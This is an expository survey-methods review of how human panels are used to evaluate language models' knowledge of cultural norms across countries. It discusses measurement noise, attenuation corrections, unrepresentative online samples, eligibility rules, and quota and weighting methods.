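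To estimate the noise, Eriksson and colleagues divided each society's respondents into two halves and calculated the mean for each half. They correlated the two sets of means across societies, one scenario at a time. If the means were exact, the halves would agree perfectly. Because each half has only half the respondents, the researchers used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the correlation for full panels. For example, a correlation of 0.68 between halves becomes 2 × 0.68 / (1 + 0.68), or about 0.81. The corrected correlation is the reliability of the survey means.

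The highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with the survey is the square root of the survey's reliability. With a reliability of 0.81, a model that predicted the true mean of every society would still have a correlation of only 0.90, which is the average ceiling Eriksson and colleagues found. At that reliability, about a fifth of the measured variance between societies is sampling noise.

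A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Claude's averages were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.94, but GPT-5.4's had a reliability of only 0.59. The correction for attenuation adjusts for both kinds of noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For an observed correlation of 0.27, a survey reliability of 0.81 and a model reliability of 0.77, the corrected correlation is 0.27 / √(0.81 × 0.77), or about 0.34.

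| | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The corrected figures estimate how well a model would do with unlimited attempts against a survey with unlimited respondents. They overstate how well GPT-5.4 does in practice, because its answers are inconsistent and a user who asks a question gets only one of them. Correcting only for the survey's noise would raise its correlation to about 0.27.

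Noise also lowers the compression ratio. It makes the survey means more spread out than the true norms, so the models appear to underestimate differences more than they do. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.60 for the survey means and 0.28 for a model's estimates, a ratio of 0.47. If a fifth of the survey variance is noise, the true standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.36), or about 0.54, and the ratio rises to 0.52. For the four models, the corrected ratios were between 0.47 and 0.54.

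These corrections remove only random error. If a questionnaire is translated misleadingly, both halves of the panel read the same wording, and their agreement counts as evidence of a real norm.

Careless answering could cause the same problem. The survey told participants to tick both "very interested" and "extremely interested" to show they had read the question. Only 61 percent of the full sample passed the attention checks, and the pass rate differed greatly between societies. Suppose talking at a party has a true mean rating of 2.0 in two societies, but 40 percent of respondents in one society click at random. Random clicks average 0, so that society's mean falls to 1.2. The 0.8-point gap would appear in both halves of the panel even though the norms are identical.

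Someone who fails an attention check may still have answered some questions carefully, and the Global Study's main findings held when the team excluded everyone who had failed. Eriksson and colleagues do not report repeating the AI comparison without those respondents. Doing so would be useful because the models made larger errors for societies whose mean ratings varied less between scenarios, and random clicking would reduce that variation. Cautious use of the scale, or norms that really are less sharply divided, would also reduce it.

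All four models were more accurate for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. Most of this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how widely a society's ratings varied and how unusual its norms were. The models' larger errors for less developed societies may therefore come partly from these features of the panels' ratings, not just from a lack of knowledge about those societies.

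### A panel of mostly students

The survey used convenience samples recruited through email, social media and survey organisations. Respondents received money, vouchers or course credit. On average, 70 percent of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. Such a panel could misrepresent a country, but how much that matters depends on whether students differ across countries in the same way as the general populations do.

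As evidence that their samples reflect the wider populations, Eriksson and colleagues compared respondents' answers to questions about values with nationally representative data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Across about 70 societies, the correlations were 0.73 for views on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God.

These correlations are high enough to show that the panels capture real differences between countries. They don't show that a panel's answers match its country's average, since every student sample could be more liberal than its country by the same amount. The correlations are also for values on which countries differ widely. Student samples that reliably show which countries are more religious could still be unreliable about phone use on buses, where countries differ little and an unusual group of respondents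 could change a country's position.

The check is also most relevant to the behaviours on which the models did best. Norms about vulgar behaviour follow the same moral divide as religion and sexual ethics, so the survey probably measures national differences over kissing better than those over reading a newspaper. The models' low correlations for ordinary behaviours may therefore partly reflect measurement error in the panels, but this is unlikely to explain the overall result. If the survey's means correlated at only 0.75 with the true national averages, a model that reproduced those averages perfectly would still score about 0.75, far above Gemini's 0.33.

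The other evidence is a comparison of the mean ratings from students alone with those from the full sample. In 54 societies with enough students, the two sets of means had a correlation of 0.98. This is less informative than it looks, because most of the full sample are those same students. The non-students were recruited through the same channels, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people such as retired farmers would answer.

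As a better test, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students in each society instead of people in general. Its estimates changed a good deal, but their correlation with the students' actual ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. GPT-5's failure therefore did not come from describing the whole population when the panel was mostly students. It was evidently also poor at predicting how students differ between countries. The researchers agree that representative data on everyday norms would provide a stronger test.

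Such data exist for other topics. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the European Social Survey, which draws probability samples. Two small open models answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion as if they were respondents from 30 countries. When one of them was given only a person's age and sex, the median correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and more personal details did not consistently improve it. But an average of neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to the real levels than the model did and ranked the countries about as well.

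In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), a Claude model's averages for the 27 European Union countries correlated at 0.63 and 0.65 with survey averages on two outcomes. These figures and Wang's are well above the 0.23 to 0.33 for everyday norms. The difference could come from better panels or from the topics, since people publish far more about attitudes to immigration than about whether humming on a bus is acceptable. Models also seem to make countries too similar when the topic is values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models answer as a person from a given country, they move towards that country's measured values but stop short of them. This compression therefore also appears outside comparisons with mostly-student panels.

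### Better than most Americans at American norms

According to Eriksson and colleagues, a 2026 study by the same research group found that language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of this kind in detail.

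The human ratings came from 555 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, drawn from a set of 555 that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) gives the average for each behaviour, from 0.71 for fighting to more than 7 for talking. Strimling and colleagues asked models to predict the average rating of each scenario. GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96 percent of participants.

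However, people gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the average. Suppose five people rate crying on a bus 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, so that the average is 4. A model that guesses 4.7 is closer to the average than four of the five, but the person who answered 7 may still know that most people disapprove.

Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because people rating a behaviour's appropriateness report a shared standard more than a personal taste. That is probably true of fighting at a job interview, but less true of kissing at the cinema. They acknowledge that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

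The models' largest errors may also come from how they interpret a scenario. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. The researchers think that people imagined reading hymns or scripture, while the model interpreted the scenario as someone absorbed in a book during the service.

Even with a perfectly fair comparison, a model could beat most people in one country and fail to tell countries apart. In the example below, a model gives the same estimates for two imaginary societies:

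| | Society A | Society B | The model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Using a phone in a library | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Arguing at a funeral | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

The estimates are off by 0.2 points on average, less than most individuals' ratings would be. Within each society, the model ranks the three scenarios correctly. But its estimates don't reflect that people in society A are stricter about phones in libraries and more relaxed about talking at parties. A test in a single country can't reveal this failure, because most of the variation there is between acts that people nearly everywhere would rank in the same order.

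In the 90-society data, Eriksson and colleagues compared each model's average error with how far each respondent's ratings were from those of others in the same society. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to a society's mean ratings than 82 percent of its respondents were. The other three models averaged between 46 and 58 percent, but their figures for individual societies ranged from 2 to 99 percent. Claude had the best result in this comparison but the lowest correlation across societies, 0.23.

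## Asking people to judge what their group or other groups believe

In the American study of everyday norms, only the models predicted other people's ratings. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used data in which people made predictions too. For each statement, participants said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Researchers can check this second, group-level judgement against what the other participants said about themselves.

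### Sharing the majority's view and predicting it

The 4,407 statements came from news reports, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases built for AI research, and online participants. They range from "A ball is round" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each of 2,046 people judged 50 statements chosen at random, so each statement got about 23 pairs of answers. If at least half the people who judged a statement agreed with it, the majority answer was "agree".

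Each person then gets two scores. Consensus is the share of statements on which their own view matches the majority's, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two into a commonsensicality score, √(consensus × awareness). Someone who shares the majority's view on 41 of 50 statements and correctly predicts it on 39 would score √(0.82 × 0.78), or about 80 percent. The median participant scored 79.4 percent, and answering at random would give about 50 percent.

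This score combines knowledge with endorsement. A person who always knows what most people think but shares their view only half the time gets √(0.5 × 1), or 71 percent, well below the median. Counting both makes sense if having common sense means believing what one's community believes. Awareness alone is a better measure of whether an AI system understands a group.

### How 35 models scored

Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as one more respondent. They asked it for its own view and its prediction in separate chats so that one answer couldn't influence the other. For each question, they recorded whichever of "yes" or "no" the model gave the higher probability. The majority answers still came only from people.

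| | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B, the best model | 82.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, a small open model from 2022 | 80.4% |
| Median person | 79.4% |
| Average of the 35 models | 71.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 46.5% |

The researchers ranked each model among people by comparing it with each participant on that participant's 50 statements. Mixtral scored higher than 64.5 percent of participants, but 25 of the 35 models ranked below the median person. The results only cover models up to GPT-5, from August 2025, which did not beat Mixtral.

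Small differences in rank mean little, because 50 statements are a short test. Someone who shares the majority's view 80 percent of the time could easily match it on between 69 and 91 percent of 50 random statements. The majority answers are also uncertain when opinion is nearly even. Claude 3 Opus lost a mark for disagreeing that eighty percent of success is showing up, but only 12 of 21 people agreed with that statement, and another 21 might well have produced the opposite answer.

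Most models had similar scores for consensus and awareness, so the weaker models were also wrong about what most participants thought. A model could in principle lose marks by declining to take sides even if it correctly predicted what people think. However, models gave different answers about themselves and about most people only about 10 percent of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Fourteen of the 35 models did so when the statement supported abortion rights.

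Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models know how widely people share a belief. In this test, each statement gets a score. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that running a country takes experience, and 21 expected most others to agree. Consensus is twice the distance between the share who agree and one half, which gives 0.73. Awareness here is the share who expected most others to agree, 21/22 or 0.95. The statement's score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83.

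The researchers treated each model's probability of "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. The best models' statement scores correlated with the human ones at 0.41 to 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. Nguyen and colleagues compare these figures with 0.60, the correlation between two random halves of the human panel. That standard is too low, because the models' scores are compared with those of the full panel. With the Spearman-Brown correction, a model that gave the true scores would correlate with the full panel at about 0.87, so the models fell further short of the best possible result than the published comparison suggests.

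### Whose common sense it is

The participants were English-speaking U.S. residents recruited in September 2022 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 80 percent were white, 62 percent had at least a four-year degree, 50 percent were Democrats, and 26 percent were Republicans. A different political balance could have reversed the majority view on some of the campaign statements.

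The results therefore don't carry over to other countries. The statements were in English, and many came from American politics. The question also didn't specify who "most other people" were. An American participant probably took the phrase to mean other Americans, but a model's answers may have reflected everyone who writes in English. Nguyen and colleagues point out that other researchers can apply the method to any population. A study in several countries would need to name the group in the question and collect new statements in each country, since a translated list would still reflect what Americans find worth saying.

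### False consensus

People often overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call false consensus. This can be rational. Suppose someone likes herring and knows nothing else about their group's tastes. If every share from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, their best estimate is that 67 percent of the group like it. A member who dislikes herring should estimate 33 percent. If both also know the tastes of the same 20 other members, their estimates should differ by only about 4 points. A large gap between the estimates of people who hold a view and people who don't therefore suggests that panellists are judging the group by themselves, or by friends who resemble them.

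A panel's average can hide people's tendency to assume that others share their opinions. If 60 percent agree with a statement and everyone assumes that most people think as they do, 60 percent will correctly predict the majority view. The panel appears to know something about the group, although each member's prediction only repeats their own opinion.

The American data give some evidence on both sides. Since 21 of 22 people expected most others to agree about experience in government, at least two of the three who disagreed knew they were in the minority. But participants' awareness scores were generally close to their consensus scores. Awareness would be clearly higher if people knew the majority's view regardless of their own. Similar scores are expected if people assume that others share their views, though other mistakes could also produce them. Anyone could check this by using the public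 data to compare the predictions of people who agreed with each statement with those of people who did not.

Asking people only what others believe can also mislead. Suppose 40 percent of a town privately support a rule about dress, but 80 percent believe that most of their neighbours support it. A researcher who asked only about the neighbours would record the rule as widely accepted. That would be wrong for a system that describes what the townspeople believe, though it may be the more useful answer for a visitor deciding what to wear, because people may enforce a rule they think everyone else supports. Cultural consensus theory, which Pothugunta and Lalor applied to AI models, can't reveal the difference between private and perceived support if the panel answers only one of the two questions.

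### What people in nine countries say matters most

Fixed statements limit people to the topics researchers thought of. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses people's own descriptions of the artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture that they considered most important. These descriptions were part of a larger survey of about 4,100 people in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea, described in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026).

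Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the answers into 11 facets of culture, plus a category for everything else. An answer could get several labels. Each facet's share of a country's labels forms the country's profile, part of which looks like this for five of the countries:

| Share of labels | Brazil | France | India | Italy | Japan | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 32% | 36% | 48% | 50% | 56% | 45% |
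| Social practices and customs | 18% | 10% | 16% | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| Cuisine | 11% | 14% | 1% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 12% | 5% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Performance and art | 8% | 9% | 3% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Religious rituals | 3% | 4% | 10% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Sport | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

The team checked 258 labelled answers and found 97 percent of the labels correct, but this check did not cover missing labels. One Japanese respondent wrote "shrines and temples", and an Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya, one of the country's most important Hindu sites. Both answers were labelled only as architecture, though both people may have had religion in mind. The large share for architecture therefore comes partly from the labelling, and probably also from a question that mentioned artifacts first.

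Another question in the same survey supports this. Respondents chose the three social identities most important to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition came first with 48 percent, ahead of family with 39 percent. The list included no buildings, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a profile of what matters to a country depends on how researchers ask.

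### Comparing the profiles with three models

The researchers gave 85 prompts about each country, in its language, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and collected five replies to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the facets mentioned in each reply. Each model's profile of a country consisted of each facet's share of all the mentions in that model's replies about the country.

Gemini's profiles were closest to the human ones in six countries, and GPT-4o's were closest in France, Italy and Mexico. Claude's were consistently the furthest from them. GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries that are culturally more distant from the United States, although nine countries is a small sample for establishing a trend. All three models covered the facets much more evenly than people did. Their errors were also nearly the same, with correlations of about 0.97 between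 models. Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias from similar training data and describe cultures as a tourist would see them.

The scoring alone could produce much of this result. A facet counts once per reply, whether the model writes five paragraphs about it or half a sentence. A long reply that mentions all 11 facets therefore gives each about 9 percent, while a person who answers "Colosseum, Vesuvius" contributes only to architecture. Most of the prompts also asked for a general description of the country, and only about a fifth mentioned culture. People would probably have covered more facets too if they had written several paragraphs in reply to "Tell me about Italy".

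Covering the facets evenly would also make the models' errors look alike. Each model's error is its share minus the panel's, so the panel's figure is part of every error. Across the 11 facets, the average human profile has a standard deviation of about 12 points. If two models' profiles varied independently around 9 percent, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, their errors would still correlate at 144 / (144 + 4), or 0.97. The models may well share a bias, but this correlation is not good evidence of it.

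The same problem affects comparisons between countries. One of the measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. An even description would score 0.71 for Brazil and 0.50 for Japan, because Japanese respondents' answers were more concentrated in one category. It would be fairer to ask the models the survey question, limit them to a sentence or two and label their answers in the same way as the people's.

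### Important, familiar or merely famous

None of the Indian answers were labeled as sport, although almost everyone in India has heard of cricket. Only 1 percent of the Indian labels were for cuisine. People leave out many things they know well, either because those things seem too ordinary to mention or because they don't think of them as culture, so these profiles don't measure familiarity.

People's answers only partly reflect importance, because they also depend on what came to mind when someone typed a short reply. To find out what matters to people, researchers could ask them to choose between pairs of things or to say what they would most regret losing. Also asking how familiar people are with each thing would help in scoring AI systems, since a model that lacks information about a local festival has a different fault from one that describes the festival as a minor event when residents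 consider it central.

Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues argue that asking residents lets a community define its own identity. That is a good reason to ask them, but residents can repeat stereotypes too. One French respondent answered with the baguette, the beret and snails. Another added wine, cheese, sailor's shirts, moustaches for men and a grumbling tone of voice. They may have been joking, or naming what they think sets France apart from its neighbours. Other panellists named Borobudur, the Berlin Wall and the Colosseum, which are among the most visited sights in their countries. Critics could easily accuse a model that gave these answers of presenting a tourist's view of the country.

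AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise national profiles for treating a country as one culture. The survey in India was in English, so the profile leaves out most people who don't read English. A Hindu temple may be central to one Indian and mean little to another, and the average of their answers describes neither of them.

### Eighty people rank how much countries differ

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, used a panel to judge cultural variation worldwide. It takes up the argument of Saha and colleagues that models should know where cultures differ, not just individual facts about them. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, five from each of 16 world regions. The panellists ranked nine domains, such as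 religion, currency and house numbers, by how much they expected answers to vary between countries.

The researchers then asked eight models the same question about each of 170 countries and recorded the probability of every possible answer. For each model, they compared these probabilities between every pair of countries to produce a table of how similar the answers were. They summarised the table with two numbers calculated from its eigenvalues. The effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the table, and the spectral gap ratio measures how strongly one shared pattern dominates the rest. Romney and colleagues also used eigenvalues to check whether a panel shared a single culture.

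Four imaginary countries show how the measures work. The figures below use a common definition of effective rank, which counts the eigenvalues but gives small ones less weight. The gap is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, divided by the largest.

| How similar the countries are | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap | Domain the researchers give as an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
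| All identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | House numbers |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | Religion |
| Every pair half alike | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | Food |
| Nothing in common | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | Currency |

Religion and currency both have a small gap, but religion has far fewer patterns because many countries share a few large religions. Food has many patterns and a large gap because countries share staples but have their own dishes.

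Models trained to follow instructions came closer to the human ranking than older models, but larger models were not consistently better. Llama-8B did best, ahead of a larger version with 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested only open models and asked everything in English, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### The result on food

All eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine had nothing in common with its neighbours'. The researchers conclude that models learn national food as a set of separate, stereotyped labels. (MBZUAI also reports that GPT-2, a model from 2019, treated every domain as nearly the same everywhere. If GPT-2 was one of the eight, the result on food can hold for only seven.)

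The human ranking gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. Panellists put convenient foods near the common end but national dishes near the country-specific end, with currency, so the panel and the models seem to agree on national dishes. The panellists ranked only how much things vary between countries, not which countries have similar food, so their ranking can't show that food forms regional clusters, though that is plausible.

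The measure may also miss similarities that a model can identify. If two countries count as similar only when the same answers are likely for both, a model that answers paella for Spain and risotto for Italy appears to treat the countries as unrelated, even though it may be able to identify both as rice dishes from southern Europe. Asking models which countries' cuisines are most alike would test this directly.

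Some evidence suggests that the measure matters in practice. The researchers had six models recommend breakfast recipes to a simulated user, which GPT-4o played using descriptions of ten real volunteers. In 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Google's Gemma models did worse, although they do well on tests of cultural facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which model had produced what, and their ranking was similar to the automatic judge's. They also found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés. Since the six models came from only a few families, the Llama models may have done better for reasons unrelated to what they know about cultural structure.

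### When a judgement is evidence about the group

A person's judgement about a group is more trustworthy when they have seen many of its members doing the thing in question. Someone in Osaka has seen how thousands of people behave on trains, but has probably seen very little of how people in Paraguay eat breakfast. The 80 panellists had to judge variation across the whole world. Their rankings are good evidence of what people expect, but those expectations may come from school geography, restaurants and television. Even agreement among panellists from all 16 regions would not show that the rankings are accurate, since people in different regions can share the same stereotypes.

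For some of the nine domains, data could have replaced expectations. Public records show which countries use the euro, and censuses and surveys record religion. Researchers could calculate both spectral measures from such data and compare them with the models' figures and the panel's ranking. If the panel was accurate on currency and religion, its ranking of food would be easier to believe.

A new panel could also be tested on everyday norms by predicting the average ratings that Eriksson and colleagues have measured for 90 societies, including the panel's own. That would show how quickly people's accuracy falls with distance, and provide a human score for the task on which the four models did badly. People may do no better than the models at saying whether Brazilians or Germans are stricter about singing on a bus.

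### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions about other people can also help identify the correct answer to a factual question. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and for their estimate of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In the standard example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Sixty-five percent say yes, but on average people predict that 75 percent will. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it gets 35 percent instead of the predicted 25. It is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg.

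The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others will think it is Philadelphia, a much more famous city. People who think it is Philadelphia have no particular reason to expect disagreement. If the 65 percent who say yes predict 80 percent agreement, and the 35 percent who say no predict that 66 percent will say yes, the average prediction is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 66, or about 75 percent.

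This method could correct some errors that voting and cultural consensus theory leave in an answer key. Students in Romney and colleagues' quiz who knew the star of *Spartacus*, for example, may well have expected most others to get it wrong. The method might therefore suit questions whose correct answer only a minority knows, such as what a rare ritual object is for. Unlike cultural consensus theory, it also works with a single question.

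The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that is more common than people predict, is unsuitable for customs that vary within a country. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people live in the north, where guests take off their shoes, and 30 percent live in the south, where guests keep them on. Southerners know the northern custom and correctly predict that 70 percent of people will answer "off". Northerners have hardly heard of the southern custom and predict 90 percent. The average prediction is therefore 84 percent for "off" and 16 percent for "on". Because 30 percent actually answer "on", the method would pick the southern custom as the answer for the whole country.

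The method is unsuited to questions about opinions and values. If researchers want to know what most people believe, the most common answer is correct by definition, even if everyone expected it to be even more common than it was.

A surprisingly popular answer can still be a useful sign that a minority knows something the majority doesn't, such as a fact or a custom of their own. Researchers can then ask those panellists to explain their answer before deciding whether to correct the key or add a second answer. To find such answers, they would need to ask for predicted percentages, because Nguyen and colleagues' yes-or-no question about most people doesn't provide an average prediction. They would also need many more than five panellists. Even with 100, a result of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, barely less than the 10-point difference in the Philadelphia example.

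## Recruiting comparable panels across countries

Most of the improvements suggested so far need larger panels, and in many countries researchers struggle to fill even small ones. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used answers from large face-to-face surveys to train small AI models to reflect the values of people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The researchers wanted people from each country to judge the results, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so nobody from those countries took part. For those two countries, the only evidence that the training worked is that the grades another AI model gave the trained models moved closer to each country's scores in an older survey of middle managers.

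Myung and colleagues had the same trouble in eight of BLEnD's 16 places (Algeria, South Korea, North Korea, Azerbaijan, West Java, Assam, Northern Nigeria and Ethiopia) and recruited five people directly in each. In the United Kingdom, 119 people each answered roughly 20 to 30 of the 500 questions, while in Ethiopia the same five people answered all of them. One person with unusual habits can therefore affect the whole Ethiopian answer key but only a small part of the British one.

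The number of countries in a dataset is a poor measure of how well it covers them. PRISM, a collection of people's preferences between AI replies, spans 75 countries. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it has nine participants from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

### Who joins an online panel

BLEnD's recruitment records show how much panels from the same website can differ:

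| BLEnD panel | Members | Under 30 | Master's degree or doctorate | Always lived in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 13% | 16% | 76% |
| United States | 87 | 37% | 18% | 55% |
| Mexico | 86 | 59% | 14% | 76% |
| Indonesia | 40 | 45% | 48% | 5% |
| Iran | 50 | 48% | 52% | 8% |
| China | 59 | 64% | 54% | 2% |

Only one of the 59 Chinese panellists had always lived in China, and more than half had a postgraduate degree. Many were probably studying or working abroad. They would remember what their own school served for lunch but may know less about what Chinese schools serve now. If a model scores higher on Britain than on China, part of the difference could come from comparing a mostly settled British panel of all ages with a young, highly educated and mobile Chinese one.

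Direct recruitment did not produce more typical panels. The five Azerbaijanis and five West Javanese were all under 30. All five Ethiopians were men and all five Assamese were women, and four people in each of these two groups had a master's degree.

Online samples differ most from the population in education. The *Online Appendix for "Online Surveys in Latin America"*, by Castorena, Lupu and colleagues, compares nine online surveys from 2020 and 2021 with census figures. In Colombia, 43 percent of the population had no schooling or only primary schooling, but 0.7 percent of the sample did. In Brazil, 48 percent of the population had only primary education, compared with 7.5 percent of the 2021 sample.

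Lack of internet access explains only part of this. About 70 percent of Colombians used the internet in 2020. Even if everyone offline belonged to the least educated group, that group would still make up about 18 percent of the people online ((43 − 30) / 70). Lack of access could therefore account for at most about 25 of the 42 missing percentage points. The rest must come from who signs up with the survey company and who accepts an invitation.

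Language narrows the pool further. In six Prolific experiments on an unrelated topic, *SCOOTER* (2025) found that participants mostly spoke Germanic, Romance or Slavic languages. South Africans were overrepresented, and few participants were citizens of Asian countries. Researchers sometimes add a language barrier themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected people's preferences between AI replies in five countries, required basic English because the instructions were in English and reviewers needed to read participants' explanations. Education was the hardest trait for its researchers to balance, and they think the English requirement contributed. They were also trying to match each country's generative AI users, who may differ from its general population.

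Collins et al. (2024) combined 31 datasets from nine low- and middle-income countries and found that most samples recruited remotely had too many men, heads of households, city-dwellers, and younger and more educated people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Remote Survey Methods Brief* (2024) reports that people with less than a basic education were underrepresented by 20 percentage points in calls to random phone numbers and by 25 in recruitment through social media. Face-to-face surveys and calls to people whom interviewers had already met came closer to national figures, but they also included too few older adults.

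Researchers can't assume that a sample with many city dwellers overrepresents the capital. In Castorena and colleagues' data, Lima residents made up 32 percent of the Peruvian sample and 31 percent of the population, while Bogotá residents made up only 8 percent of the Colombian sample but 17 percent of the population.

### Asking a skewed panel about the country

The people who judged the PLURAL models were also unrepresentative. Of the 68 Indians, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men. Of the 33 Japanese, only 3 were under 30. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in the country, instead of which one the evaluator agreed with. Asking about the country can help if evaluators know how their own views differ from other people's. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they cared more about individual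 expression.

Still, a 25-year-old man in Delhi may know little about the values of elderly women in a village, and people tend to assume that others think as they do. The researchers accept that their question reduces the sampling bias without removing it. They also asked evaluators which answer fitted their own values, but the paper does not report those results, which would show how often the two answers differed. If they nearly always matched, the judgements about India would mostly reflect the values of young Indian men.

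### Who counts as a member of the culture

Researchers also have to decide who is eligible. The usual rules use nationality, where a person lived before turning 18, or how much of their life they have spent in the country. Four imaginary people show how the rules differ:

| Person | Has the nationality | Mostly lived there before 18 | Has lived there for over half their life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 10, is now 40 and still a citizen | Yes | Yes | No |
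| Arrived at 25, is now 60 and became a citizen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Born there to foreign parents, never left, not a citizen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arrived at 25, is now 45, not a citizen | No | No | No |

None of the three rules requires a person to live in the country now. An emigrant who has been away for thirty years meets two of them, while an immigrant who has lived there for twenty years meets none.

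CulturalBench used nationality and residence before 18 as its main criteria. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), a study of African American English, required both and also selected participants by self-reported ethnicity. Requiring childhood residence makes sense for studying a variety of English that many speakers learn at home. But each extra rule shrinks the pool, and the nationality rule excludes people who grew up in the United States but are not US nationals.

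Myung and colleagues wanted native speakers who were originally from the place and had spent more than half their lives there. The half-lifetime rule makes eligibility depend on age. Someone who leaves at 18 and never returns meets it until 36, while someone who arrives at 25 doesn't meet it until after 50 and would still be excluded for not being originally from the place. The native-speaker rule can also exclude minorities who have never lived anywhere else. A person from Northern Nigeria whose first language is not Hausa would not qualify for the Hausa-speaking panel, however well they know the region.

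The best rule for choosing panelists depends on the question. For school lunches or children's games, it makes sense to ask people who grew up in the country, including some who have since left, though their answers will describe the years when they were children. For how people behave on buses today, current residence matters more, and a long-settled immigrant may be a better judge than an emigrant. Saha and colleagues asked participants what type of region they grew up in and where they had spent most of their time before 18, which suits a study of what readers have picked up over a lifetime. *SCOOTER* lists nationality, country of birth and country of residence among the fields in Prolific's standard export, so researchers could report all three instead of just the one they used for screening. It doesn't list education or city residence, so researchers have to ask about those themselves.

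### Quotas and weighting

Suppose 60 percent of a country's people live in the countryside, where 90 percent know a certain dish, and 40 percent live in cities, where 40 percent know it. The true national share is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70 percent. In an online panel of 90 city-dwellers and 10 rural people, the expected share is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90, or 45 percent.

A quota fixes this during recruitment by taking 60 rural people and 40 from cities. Weighting fixes it afterwards by giving each rural answer a weight of 60/10, or 6, and each urban answer a weight of 40/90, or 0.44. The expected result is then the correct 70 percent. But the weighted figure depends heavily on the ten rural respondents, so its 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the quota sample of the same size.

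Both methods assume that rural panelists resemble other rural people. If the ten rural panelists are young graduates with good internet connections, perhaps only 60 percent of them know the dish. The weighted figure is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 percent. It would look representative because the urban and rural shares match the census, but it would be 18 points too low.

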